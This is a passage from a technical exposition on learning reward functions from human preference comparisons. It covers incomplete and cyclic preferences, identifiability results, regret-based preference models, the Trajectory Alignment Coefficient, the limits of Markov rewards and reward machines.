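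The excess can be far greater. For 100 mutually incomparable trajectories, the method produces lists of 100 numbers when lists of two would be enough. Its running time, of order $|T|(|T| + w^2)$, is polynomial in the number of trajectories, which grows exponentially with the horizon. The method is therefore practical for a sample of trajectories that somebody has compared, but not for all the trajectories of a realistic environment.

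A partial order can still have a single best trajectory. In the example, $\tau_6$ is better than all six others, although eight pairs are incomparable. Incomparable pairs prevent a single best trajectory only if they occur at the top. Wirth and Fürnkranz make a common simplification, which often holds, when they say that a partial order has no unique highest rank and that one can therefore determine at most a Pareto front, the set of trajectories that no other trajectory beats.

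One number per trajectory is enough if the numbers only have to preserve the person's strict preferences. By Szpilrajn's theorem, every partial order can be extended to a total order, and for finitely many trajectories, a utility function for that total order gives the preferred trajectory the higher number in every strict preference. But it also ranks every incomparable pair, adding preferences the person never expressed. A reward model with a single output does the same, because it cannot represent two trajectories as incomparable.

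### Forced answers on incomparable pairs

An annotator whose preferences are transitive but incomplete can still produce a cycle if they have to pick a winner in every comparison.

Call the fast drive A⁻, the version that is a minute quicker A, and the safer drive B. The annotator prefers A to A⁻ and finds B incomparable with both. In each comparison with B the annotator has to pick a winner arbitrarily, so there are four possibilities:

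| A⁻ against B | A against B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A⁻ | A | Ranking A, A⁻, B |
| B | A | Ranking A, B, A⁻ |
| B | B | Ranking B, A, A⁻ |
| A⁻ | B | Cycle: A over A⁻, A⁻ over B, B over A |

If the annotator tosses a coin each time, a cycle appears with probability one quarter. A cycle becomes more likely with more versions of the same drive. With $k$ successively better versions, all incomparable with B, there are $2^k$ ways to answer the $k$ questions about B. Only $k + 1$ are consistent, since consistent answers must place B at one point in the sequence of versions. That is 6 out of 32 for five versions and 11 out of 1,024 for ten.

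The labels alone don't distinguish such a cycle from one caused by cyclic preferences or inattention. A count of cycles in forced answers may therefore overstate how often people's preferences are intransitive. Labels can also look like a complete ranking when the annotator has none in mind. In this example, an annotator who settles every hard case by picking the quicker drive will never produce a cycle.

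Better response options could separate these cases. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment designed to tell strict preference, indifference and indecision apart in choices without risk. Some subjects had to choose from every menu, others could decline, and all could select more than one item. Selecting several items is a natural way to express indifference, while declining to choose can express indecision. In other experiments of this kind, with real goods, subjects who could defer a choice were generally more consistent than subjects who had to choose.

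For trajectories, the equivalent would be to offer "equally good" and "cannot compare" as separate answers and to store them separately. If "cannot compare" were recorded as a tie, A⁻ would tie with B and B would tie with A, while A remained strictly better than A⁻. By Suzumura's condition, no total preorder agrees with all three labels. If the dataset leaves out the two comparisons with B, a ranking can agree with the remaining label.

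## How does a reward function rank trajectories, and what does the ranking leave out?

People's comparisons can contain cycles and gaps, but a reward function always produces a total preorder, because it ranks trajectories by a single number, the discounted return:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \gamma^{h-1}\,R(s_h, a_h).$$

This ranking is usually not a total order, because many trajectories tie. Suppose the button-pressing robot gets a reward of 1 for each L and 0 for each R, without discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Then LL has a return of 2, LR and RL have 1, and RR has 0. With ten presses there are 1,024 trajectories but only 11 possible returns, since only the number of Ls matters. Discounting can break such ties. At $\gamma = 0.9$, LR has a return of 1 and RL has 0.9, and with ten presses all 1,024 returns differ.

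Changing the discount factor can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a delivery robot can either collect a parcel worth 1 at the first step or walk on and collect one worth 2 at the third. The returns are 1 and $2\gamma^2$. The later parcel ranks higher when $\gamma = 0.9$, because its return is 1.62, but lower when $\gamma = 0.5$, because its return falls to 0.5. The order switches at $\gamma \approx 0.71$. A reward function therefore determines a ranking only together with a discount factor.

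### Many rewards, one ranking

Returns of 0, 1 and 2 rank three trajectories the same way as returns of 0, 1 and 10, but the gaps between returns matter when chance is involved. With returns of 0, 1 and 2, a fair coin toss between the best and worst trajectories has an average return of 1, the same as the middle trajectory. With returns of 0, 1 and 10, the average is 5, so the coin toss is better than the middle trajectory.

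Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, determine how much of a reward function a learner could recover from unlimited comparisons. They do this by finding the changes to the reward that leave the comparison data exactly the same. They assume that the answers come from a reward function, that the environment is finite, and that the learner knows the discount factor. In their setting, full trajectories are infinitely long and the reward may depend on the next state. Their results use two kinds of change to the reward.

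Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving. Given a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and 0 to terminal states, it replaces $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a fragment of $n$ steps from $s_1$ to $s_{n+1}$, the intermediate values of $\Phi$ cancel, and the new return is $G + \gamma^n \Phi(s_{n+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$. In an infinitely long trajectory, the $\gamma^n \Phi(s_{n+1})$ term shrinks to zero, so all trajectories from the same start state shift by the same amount and keep their order.

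Shaping can reverse the order of two trajectories with different start states. If their returns are 5 and 4, potentials of 3 and 0 at their start states change the returns to 2 and 4. Skalse and colleagues call shaping "k-initial" if $\Phi$ has the same value $k$ at every possible start state, a condition that prevents such reversals. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) similarly prove that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of two lotteries if and only if both have the same distribution of start states.

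A zero-preserving monotonic transformation changes the sizes of the rewards for single transitions but keeps their order and leaves rewards of zero at zero, such as when rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 1 and 10. It can change the ranking of longer fragments. With $\gamma = 0.9$, earning 3 and then 0 gives a return of 3, which is higher than the 1.9 from earning 1 twice. If the 3 becomes 1.5, the single rewards keep their order, but earning 1 twice now gives the higher return. Comparisons of longer fragments can therefore provide some information about reward magnitudes even without noise, and how much they provide depends on which fragments are possible in the environment.

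The table lists the theorems. A transition is impossible if the environment never produces it, and unreachable if no possible trajectory from a start state contains it.

| Unlimited comparisons of | What they determine |
|---|---|
| Fragments, without noise (Theorem 3.10) | In every environment, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant and changing the rewards of impossible transitions preserve the ranking. Nothing beyond zero-preserving monotonic transformations and changes to impossible transitions can preserve it. Some environments attain each of these bounds. |
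| Full trajectories from the start, without noise (Theorem 3.11) | k-initial shaping, positive scaling and changes to unreachable transitions preserve the ranking. Other changes may do so too. |
| Fragments, with Bradley–Terry noise (Theorem 3.8) | The reward itself, except on impossible transitions. |
| Full trajectories from the start, with Bradley–Terry noise (Theorem 3.9) | The reward up to k-initial shaping and changes to unreachable transitions. |
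| Lotteries over full trajectories, ranked by average return (Theorem 3.12) | The reward up to k-initial shaping, positive scaling and changes to unreachable transitions. |

A zero-preserving monotonic transformation can change which policy is best, so even unlimited noiseless comparisons of fragments may not identify the best policy. In a fixed environment, noisy comparisons and comparisons of lotteries are each enough. Noisy comparisons are more informative than noiseless ones here because of a strong assumption about the annotator's mistakes.

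### How noise can reveal magnitudes

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes mistakes rarer as the difference in returns grows:

$$P(\tau' \succ \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(\tau') - G(\tau))}}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how reliable the annotator is, and many papers fix it at 1. Equal returns then give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Inverting the formula shows that if a fraction $p$ of the answers favour $\tau'$, the difference in returns is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A 73% preference implies a difference of about 1, and a 95% preference implies about 2.9.

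This is enough to distinguish the two rewards in the earlier example. With returns of 0, 1 and 2, annotators prefer the best trajectory to the middle one 73% of the time. With returns of 0, 1 and 10, they prefer it 99.99% of the time. A noiseless annotator would prefer it every time in both cases. Comparing fragments provides even more information, because Skalse and colleagues allow an empty fragment, whose return is 0. The reward for a single step then follows directly from how often annotators prefer that step to the empty fragment.

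All of this depends on the errors having the right form:

- Only the product of $\beta$ and the return affects the answers. If $\beta$ is unknown, so is the scale of the reward.
- The curve has to be logistic. If a normal distribution described the errors instead, a 95% preference would imply a difference about 2.7 times as large as a 73% preference does, not 3.0 times.
- Errors must depend on nothing but the difference in returns. An annotator who hits the wrong key on a tenth of all pairs gives 90% everywhere, which the formula reads as a difference of 2.2 for every pair, however close or far apart the trajectories are.
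- The percentages have to be known. If the true difference is 9, about one answer in 8,100 goes the wrong way, so measuring it takes many thousands of repetitions. If each pair has only one label, the dataset contains no percentages at all, and a fitted model has to estimate them by pooling pairs that it treats as similar.

The model makes testable predictions. Differences in return are additive, so if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they should prefer A to C 88% of the time.

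With limited data, features that always vary together may be a bigger problem than the form of the noise. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* describes a robot arm that has to pick up a box big enough for toys. In every training comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward for redness therefore fits the labels as well as a reward for size, but a robot following it picks the wrong box when the colours are swapped. More comparisons of the same sort would not help. The paper's remedy is to have annotators add a short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box", and to train the reward to fit the preference using that reason.

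### One reward, several rankings of segments

So far there has been only one way to rank trajectories by reward. Annotators often see short segments instead, and it is less obvious what they should compare. The usual assumption is that they compare partial returns, the sums of the rewards within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues object in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this ignores where a segment starts and ends. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but the segment stops before the crash, while another car escapes from a similar position with a scrape. The car about to crash has the higher partial return, because the scrape is penalized within its segment and the crash is not.

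They propose that people compare regret instead. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest average return obtainable from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the highest obtainable after taking action $a$ there. The regret of a segment adds up what each action gives away:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \bigl[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\bigr].$$

It is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise, and people should prefer the segment with less of it.

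*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) adds the change in expected return, which is the partial return plus $V^*$ at the end of the segment minus $V^*$ at its start. In a deterministic environment, this is regret with the sign reversed. Two small examples without discounting show how the three measures differ. In one, a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In the other, a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with a probability of one in a thousand.

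| Segments compared | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal, or two steps away from it | −2 and −2: tie | 0 and 4: towards | 0 and −4: towards |
| Buying a ticket that wins, or not buying | 99 and 0: buying | 0.9 and 0: not buying | 99 and 0: buying |

One reward function thus gives three different rankings. Knox and colleagues note that regret and partial return give the same preferences for complete trajectories that share a start state, end in a terminal state and involve no chance.

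The choice also affects what a learner can recover. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of regret-based preferences always identifies the set of optimal policies, with or without noise (Theorem 3.1). This is because the top-ranked segments are exactly those with zero regret, so they show which actions are optimal in each state.

Noiseless preferences based on partial return give no such guarantee (Theorem 3.2). Suppose a safe action gives 0, while a risky one gives either a loss of 10 or a win, with equal chances. The ranking is win, safe, loss whether the win is worth 11 or 9. But the risky action averages 0.5 if the win is worth 11 and −0.5 if it is worth 9, so the best action changes. Under regret, the ranking would change too. Both outcomes of the risky action would rank above the safe one if the win is worth 11, and below it if the win is worth 9.

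The problem can arise even when outcomes are deterministic. Suppose an agent can leave a building in one step with a penalty of 1, or in two steps with a penalty of $x$ each. If people compare only single steps, their answers show only that $x$ is less than 1. That doesn't determine which route is better, because the two-step route is better at $x = 0.4$ and worse at $x = 0.6$.

Noise fixes both of these examples, but comparisons between equally long segments still cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, because it changes both partial returns by the same amount. The constant matters a great deal when episodes can end at different times, since an agent that loses 1 point per step hurries to the goal, while one that gains 1 point per step avoids it forever. This is consistent with Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues, who allow comparisons between fragments of different lengths, which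 would reveal the constant. Comparisons between single-step segments also cannot reveal the discount factor, since it never affects the first reward. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of human feedback to fine-tune language models treat each response as a single step.

In a study by Knox and colleagues, regret predicted people's preferences better than partial return did, but both models left most of the variation in the answers unexplained. The researchers taught 50 subjects the rewards of a grid-based delivery game, expressed in dollars, and collected 1,812 preferences between short segments. They scored each model by its cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer, so lower is better. The loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of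 roughly 50%, 54% and 57% for the actual answers.

The policies learned from these preferences differed less than the theory might suggest. With the larger training sets, both the regret and partial-return models always led to near-optimal behaviour. With about 90 preferences or fewer, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had added some of the pairs to help the partial-return model, which did worse than acting at random without them. The subjects had also learned the reward beforehand, so the study shows how people turn a known reward into preferences, but not that they have a reward in mind when nobody has taught them one.

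The ranking also depends on how people are asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same kind of delivery game and tried to get people to judge segments by either partial return or regret. Showing people each segment's value on the intended measure moved their answers towards that measure, as did training them to calculate it (both p < 0.01). Changing only the question had weaker effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return (p < 0.05, with nine subjects per group), but asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect in that game. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to favour the change in expected return moved answers significantly towards regret instead.

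Subjects trained to use the partial return preference model followed it more closely than untrained subjects did, but the reward functions learned from their answers performed worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return.

### What annotators believe about the agent

The regret model assumes that people judge each action as if the agent will behave optimally afterwards, but they may not expect it to. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a model based on "bootstrapped return", which is the partial return plus the return the person believes will follow. Preferences then depend on beliefs as well as goals, but the paper shows that a learner can still infer the goals, whatever the beliefs are.

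*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) examines how annotators' beliefs about the agent's ability affect their preferences. Suppose one road to a destination runs along a cliff and another takes a long detour. Someone who expects a flawless driver will prefer the cliff road, and someone who expects mistakes will prefer the detour, even if they agree on the rewards. The paper's model keeps the form of regret but replaces the optimal policy with the policy the annotator expects the agent to follow.

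An annotator's wrong beliefs can lead to bad policies. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage when comparisons of single steps are noiseless and the trained policy satisfies all of them. If the annotator's estimate of one action's value is off by $\delta$ from the ideal belief, the average return falls by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that is $100\,\delta$, which is a weak guarantee for long tasks.

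They also ran simulations in a small grid with cliffs, where the agent took random actions some fraction of the time and a simulated annotator assumed a fraction that could be wrong. When the agent never acted randomly, preferences from an annotator who assumed no random actions led to an average return of 7.92, and preferences from one who assumed 50% random actions led to 3.47. When the agent did act randomly half the time, the same two assumptions led to −8.45 and −7.36. The correct assumption usually gave the best return, but with 10% random actions it gave 1.47, while assuming no random actions gave 3.11.

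To test whether beliefs affect real preferences, the researchers showed one group a video of a self-driving car behaving well, showed another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and showed a third no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. With 46 people per group after filtering, the group that saw the crash favoured the cautious drives more than the group that saw good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. The crash video might have made people more cautious about driving in general, although participants' written comments suggest that it lowered their opinion of this particular car.

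### Scoring a reward by its ranking

Instead of inferring a reward from a person's ranking, one can start with a candidate reward and check how well its ranking agrees with the person's. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with a standard measure of rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

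Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, and $Q$ is the number they order in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Computing it doesn't require a "true" reward, and the person can leave pairs out.

In the paper's example, driving safely has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A lottery with a 90% chance of safe driving and a 10% chance of a crash has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The reward's ranking and the person's agree on five of the six pairs of these four options, for a score of $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

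If the person ranked only the three certain outcomes, this reward would score a perfect 1. Lowering the return of a crash to −100 leaves those three in the same order but brings the lottery's average down to −1, below the return for staying parked, which raises the score for all six pairs to 1. The coefficient can therefore detect a wrong magnitude only if the person has ranked lotteries as well as trajectories.

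It also gives every pair the same weight. Suppose another reward gives 11 for staying parked and keeps 10 for safe driving and −50 for a crash. This reward also ranks only one pair differently from the person and scores 0.67, but an agent that maximises it will always stay parked.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose the better of two reward functions for a small grid game about finding food and water. All of them saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, generated from the game's own performance measure as a stand-in for an expert's preferences. Participants picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the ranking and the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a plot of the rankings too. Their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 and 1.83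 on a seven-point scale. Since the ranking came from the same measure that decided which agents were better, the study shows that the coefficient is easy to use when the ranking is right, but an expert's own ranking might be less reliable.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du et al., 2026) reports a harder test. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander, guided by one person's preferences between video clips. Agents trained on the rewards of the six who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the five who did not (p = 0.042). With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Those who saw the coefficient did only slightly less work, adjusting the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who did not.

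The coefficient can also compare two reward functions. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses it to check learned rewards against the environment's own reward. On a simulated running task, the scores of five learning methods ranged from 0.02 to 0.88.

The 2026 work on the moon lander also turns the coefficient into a training objective called Soft-TAC. It replaces the count of agreements with a smooth function of the difference in returns, $\tanh(\alpha(G(\tau) - G(\tau')))$, which levels off when the difference is large. As $\alpha$ grows, the objective comes to depend only on which pairs the reward orders correctly, so it no longer distinguishes returns of 0, 1 and 2 from returns of 0, 1 and 10. Soft-TAC therefore loses the information about magnitudes that Bradley–Terry infers from noise in the labels. But a label that strongly contradicts the learned reward has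 almost no influence on Soft-TAC, whereas it keeps a strong influence under Bradley–Terry.

On the moon lander, Soft-TAC had a success rate of 70% and Bradley–Terry 50%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). The gap was clearer in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, where the researchers labelled pairs of drives by lap time and had each method learn a reward weight for progress along the track. Under Bradley–Terry, the pairs that the reward misordered cancelled the influence of the others, and the weight stalled at 0.5. Soft-TAC raised the weight to 7.0, and its agents averaged 271 seconds per lap, compared with 278 for Bradley–Terry.

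## Which rankings can be produced by rewards given one step at a time?

Every reward function produces a ranking of trajectories, but many rankings can't be produced by any reward function. A utility function can give each whole trajectory its own number, so it can reproduce any ranking of finitely many trajectories. Rewards are more constrained, because the reward for a step counts towards every trajectory that contains it. If a robot presses one of two buttons ten times, there are 1,024 trajectories but only 20 rewards to choose, even if each button's reward can differ from press to press.

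### Two presses

Suppose the robot presses twice, and its reward depends on the button and on whether this is the first or the second press. The returns are

$$\begin{aligned} u(LL) &= r_1(L) + r_2(L), & u(RR) &= r_1(R) + r_2(R),\\ u(LR) &= r_1(L) + r_2(R), & u(RL) &= r_1(R) + r_2(L). \end{aligned}$$

Adding up each line gives the same four rewards, so

$$u(LL) + u(RR) = u(LR) + u(RL).$$

Suppose the owner wants the same button pressed twice, preferably the left one, and ranks LL first, then RR, LR and RL. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 are a compatible utility, but no rewards produce this ranking. LL would need a higher return than LR, and RR a higher return than RL, so the left-hand side of the equation would be larger than the right. Discounting does not help, because it only rescales the rewards for the second press, which can already be set separately from those for the first.

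Preferences for consistency often can't be expressed by giving each step a fixed score. A reader may accept British or American spelling but dislike a mixture. No fixed score for each spelling can express this preference, because the better spelling of one word depends on how the writer spelled the others.

The equation also shows how many of the 24 strict rankings are possible. Call two trajectories opposites if they differ in both presses, as LL and RR do, or LR and RL. Both pairs of opposites have the same total return, so if one trajectory has the highest return of all, its opposite must have the lowest. That leaves four choices for the best trajectory and two orders for the middle pair, which makes eight rankings. All eight occur. Rewards of 2 for L on the first press and 1 for L on the second give LL, LR, RL, RR, and exchanging the 2 and the 1 gives LL, RL, LR, RR. The other six follow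 from swapping the buttons' roles at one or both presses. (With ties allowed, 17 of the 75 total preorders are possible.)

If each button must give the same reward at both presses and the discount factor is strictly between 0 and 1, only two strict rankings are possible. A higher reward for L gives the ranking LL, LR, RL, RR, from best to worst, because the second press is discounted. A higher reward for R gives the reverse.

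### More presses

A similar test works for longer trajectories and any number of states, as long as rewards may depend on the step number. The test is to look for a collection of the owner's strict preferences, with repeats allowed, in which the preferred trajectories together contain the same steps, equally often, as the rejected ones. In the two-press example, LL over LR and RR over RL form such a collection. If one exists, no reward fits, because the two groups have the same total return, yet each preferred trajectory should have a higher return than the one it was preferred to. If none exists, a reward does fit, by a theorem on linear inequalities that Paul Gordan proved in 1873. A cycle is the special case in which the two groups contain the same trajectories.

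For a robot with one state and two buttons, this is the old question in probability theory of when a ranking of events by likelihood comes from numerical probabilities, which add up over outcomes as rewards add up over steps. Every ranking that comes from rewards satisfies independence, which means that if two trajectories share a press at some step, switching that press to the other button in both leaves their order unchanged. For strict rankings of up to four presses, independence is also sufficient. From five presses on, some rankings satisfy independence but do not come from rewards, as *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) recounts from a 1959 result by Charles Kraft and colleagues, so the full test is needed.

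The share of possible rankings falls very quickly:

| Presses | Strict rankings | Rankings that time-dependent rewards can produce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 8 | 1 in 3 |
| 3 | 40,320 | 96 | 1 in 420 |
| 4 | about $2.1 \times 10^{13}$ | 5,376 | 1 in 3.9 billion |
| 5 | about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ | 1,981,440 | 1 in $1.3 \times 10^{29}$ |

The entry for three presses is $8 \times 6 \times 2 = 96$. Each press has a preferred button, which gives $2^3 = 8$ possibilities, and the presses can be ordered by importance in six ways. The most important press then either outweighs the other two together or doesn't, which gives the factor of two. Even rankings that only have to satisfy independence become vanishingly rare as the number of presses grows, according to *de Finetti Lattices and Magog Triangles* (2019).

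These shares describe rankings drawn at random, but people's rankings are not random. An owner who has a favourite button for each press and weighs the presses separately will always have a ranking that step-by-step rewards can produce. The table shows how much structure a step-by-step reward assumes, but not how often real preferences lack that structure.

### Finding a reward or showing that there is none

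Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 (Theorem 4.1) that, for each of three kinds of task, some task in some environment has no matching Markov reward. The three kinds are an ordering of trajectories, an ordering of policies, and a set of acceptable policies that must all do better than the rest. The policies here are deterministic and depend only on the current state. One two-state example covers all three kinds: the agent should use each of two actions exactly once. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes each action optimal in each state, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal as well. A more familiar example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which.

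Another of their examples is less convincing because it asks for a reward that separates two policies which differ only in a state neither ever reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that these policies lead to identical outcomes, and its definition of a goal rules out preferring one to the other. Orderings of trajectories avoid this issue because they compare outcomes directly.

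A computer can check whether a given task has a reward. For trajectories the method is short. The return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so each strict preference becomes a linear inequality. A linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, then looks for the rewards that satisfy all the preferences by the widest margin $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{R,\,\epsilon}\ \epsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_R(\tau') \ge G_R(\tau) + \epsilon \ \text{ whenever } \tau \prec \tau', \qquad -1 \le R \le 1.$$

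To test whether some reward $R$ produces a given ordering, we can maximise a margin $\epsilon$ by which each trajectory's total reward must exceed that of any trajectory ranked just below it, while requiring tied trajectories to have equal totals. $R$ is bounded because doubling all the rewards would otherwise double the margin. If the largest margin is positive, the solution is a reward that realises the ordering, and if it is zero, no such reward exists. For the ranking LL, RR, LR, RL, the constraints put LL at least $2\epsilon$ above LR and RR at least $2\epsilon$ above RL. But LL and RR together have the same total reward as LR and RL together, so $\epsilon$ can only be zero.

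This takes polynomial time in the length of the list of trajectories (Theorem 4.3), but a full list grows exponentially with the horizon. For sets of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues avoid listing every policy by comparing the acceptable ones only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because a series of single-state improvements can turn any policy into an optimal one, and a series that starts at an unacceptable policy must pass through one of those neighbours before it reaches the acceptable set.

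The method requires rewards that can take any numerical value. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether a suitable reward function exists is NP-hard. Abel and colleagues prove this for orderings of policies (Theorem 4.5) by turning a logic puzzle into a reward-design problem. Each variable in the puzzle gets two final states, one for "true" and one for "false". An action that leads to either state with equal probability must be worth more than 0 and less than 1, so exactly one of the two states must have a reward of 1. Each clause of the puzzle becomes another action, which leads at random to one of three such states and must also be worth more than 0. A reward function that meets all these conditions gives a solution to the puzzle.

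A reward that works in one environment may fail in another. In the example for Theorem 4.7, the agent begins in state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability and should take action $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $a_2$ in $s_2$. In the first environment, $a_1$ means "stay" and $a_2$ means "switch", so the right behaviour ends up in $s_1$, and $s_1$ needs the higher reward. In the second environment, the two actions have the opposite effects, so $s_2$ needs the higher reward. No reward that depends only on the state works in both environments, but a reward of 1 for the correct action in each state does. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar failures exist for rewards that depend on actions, but they do not prove it. They also show that a single linear program that combines the constraints from all the environments finds a common reward if there is one.

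If rewards depend only on states and actions, a trajectory's return does not depend on the transition probabilities. So a reward that produces a given ordering of all possible state–action sequences produces the same ordering in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor.

Abel and colleagues tested how common these failures are by sampling 200 random tasks in each of many settings and checking whether a reward could express each task. The standard environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, which gives 81 policies. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed from each other. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no reward that expressed them. Tasks with more acceptable policies, or with acceptable policies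 that differed more, were harder to express. It was easier to find a reward when the acceptable policies only had to beat the others and did not also have to tie with each other. For example, if every policy except "always $a_2$" is acceptable in the two-state example, a reward can put that policy last, but any reward that makes the other three tie makes it tie with them too.

Every task was a set of acceptable policies, so the experiment did not test orderings of trajectories, although Abel and colleagues expected similar results there. They also warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they used. As with the shares in the table above, results for random tasks are weak evidence about the tasks people care about. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied three more recognisable classes: tasks with several objectives, tasks in which risk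 matters, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does (for instance, it should always be able to return to the start). They found that, in each class, a single Markov reward cannot express most of the tasks.

### Adding memory

When no Markov reward fits the ranking, one remedy is to record more of the past in the state. If the state includes the robot's first press, the reward for the second press can depend on it. For example, suppose the first press earns 0. After L, a second L earns 4 and an R earns 2, and after R, a second R earns 3 and an L earns 1. The returns of LL, RR, LR and RL are then 4, 3, 2 and 1, which matches the owner's ranking. The same construction works for every ranking in a finite environment with a finite horizon, because the state can record the whole history and the last step's reward can equal the trajectory's utility.

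Treating each history as a separate state greatly increases the number of states. For ten presses, the single state becomes 1,023. An environment with ten states, four actions and ten steps has up to $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ possible histories at the last step alone. The agent also cannot apply what it learned after one history to another. Abel and colleagues mention this "curse of dimensionality" as a reason to doubt that an agent could learn general history-based rewards.

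Bowling and colleagues describe a second remedy, which leaves the state alone and lets the reward depend on the history. If $h$ is the history so far and $t$ is the new step, the reward is the change in utility,

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history with $t$ added at the end. Without discounting, the intermediate utilities cancel when we add up the rewards along a trajectory, and what remains is the utility of the whole trajectory minus that of the empty history, which we can set to 0.

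The formula needs utilities for unfinished histories. A ranking of complete trajectories does not supply them, so the designer can choose them freely. Setting $u(L) = u(R) = 0$ postpones all reward to the second press. Setting $u(L) = 4$ and $u(R) = 3$, the utilities of their best completions, gives feedback immediately. The first press then earns 4 for L or 3 for R, and the second earns 0 for repeating the button or −2 for switching. Both choices give each of the four trajectories the same return.

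This remedy doesn't remove the need for memory. As Bowling and colleagues note, computing such a reward generally requires a complete record of the history, which may be beyond an agent or an observer with limited resources. The agent may need the record too. Suppose a coin toss decides the robot's first press. The best second press is then whichever button came up, and a policy that sees only the current state and the step number cannot choose it. (Bowling and colleagues also give exact conditions under which a Markov reward is enough, but these concern preferences over lotteries.)

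Many tasks need much less than the full history. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks the relevant facts. The definition used in *RM-VLM* (2026) has a finite set of internal states, a rule for moving between them when certain events occur in the environment, and a reward for each move. A reward that depends on the history then becomes a Markov reward on pairs of environment state and machine state. Suppose the robot should press the left button an even number of times in a thousand presses. There are $2^{1000}$ possible sequences, but the machine needs only two states, "even" and "odd". The reward is −1 for moving from even to odd and 1 for moving back, so the total is 0 for an even number and −1 for an odd one.

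*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives a less artificial example, in which an agent mines gold or platinum and receives its reward only on reaching the marketplace. The reward machine records which metal the agent found. Standard reward machines cannot represent noisy rewards because they assign a fixed number to each move. The paper extends them to handle such rewards.

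With the machine's state included, ordinary methods apply again. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves, for a related kind of automaton, that some optimal policy depends only on the current pair of states. Decades earlier, *Rewarding Behaviors*, a paper on planning under uncertainty, presented an algorithm that automatically converts a process with history-dependent rewards into an equivalent one with Markov rewards.

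A reward machine helps only if someone knows what it should record or can infer this from the comparisons. A ranking with no pattern may need as many machine states as there are histories. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 ways of stating an objective and shows that reward machines, objectives based on long-run average reward, and a logic for statements about time can each express some task that the other two cannot.

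Markov rewards remain popular because they reduce the computation needed for planning. Abel and Ho (2026) note in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that these rewards allow dynamic programming, which finds the best action for each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. If an agent in a single state presses one of two buttons ten times, dynamic programming takes ten comparisons, while a general utility could require checking all 1,024 trajectories.

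### The nearest Markov reward

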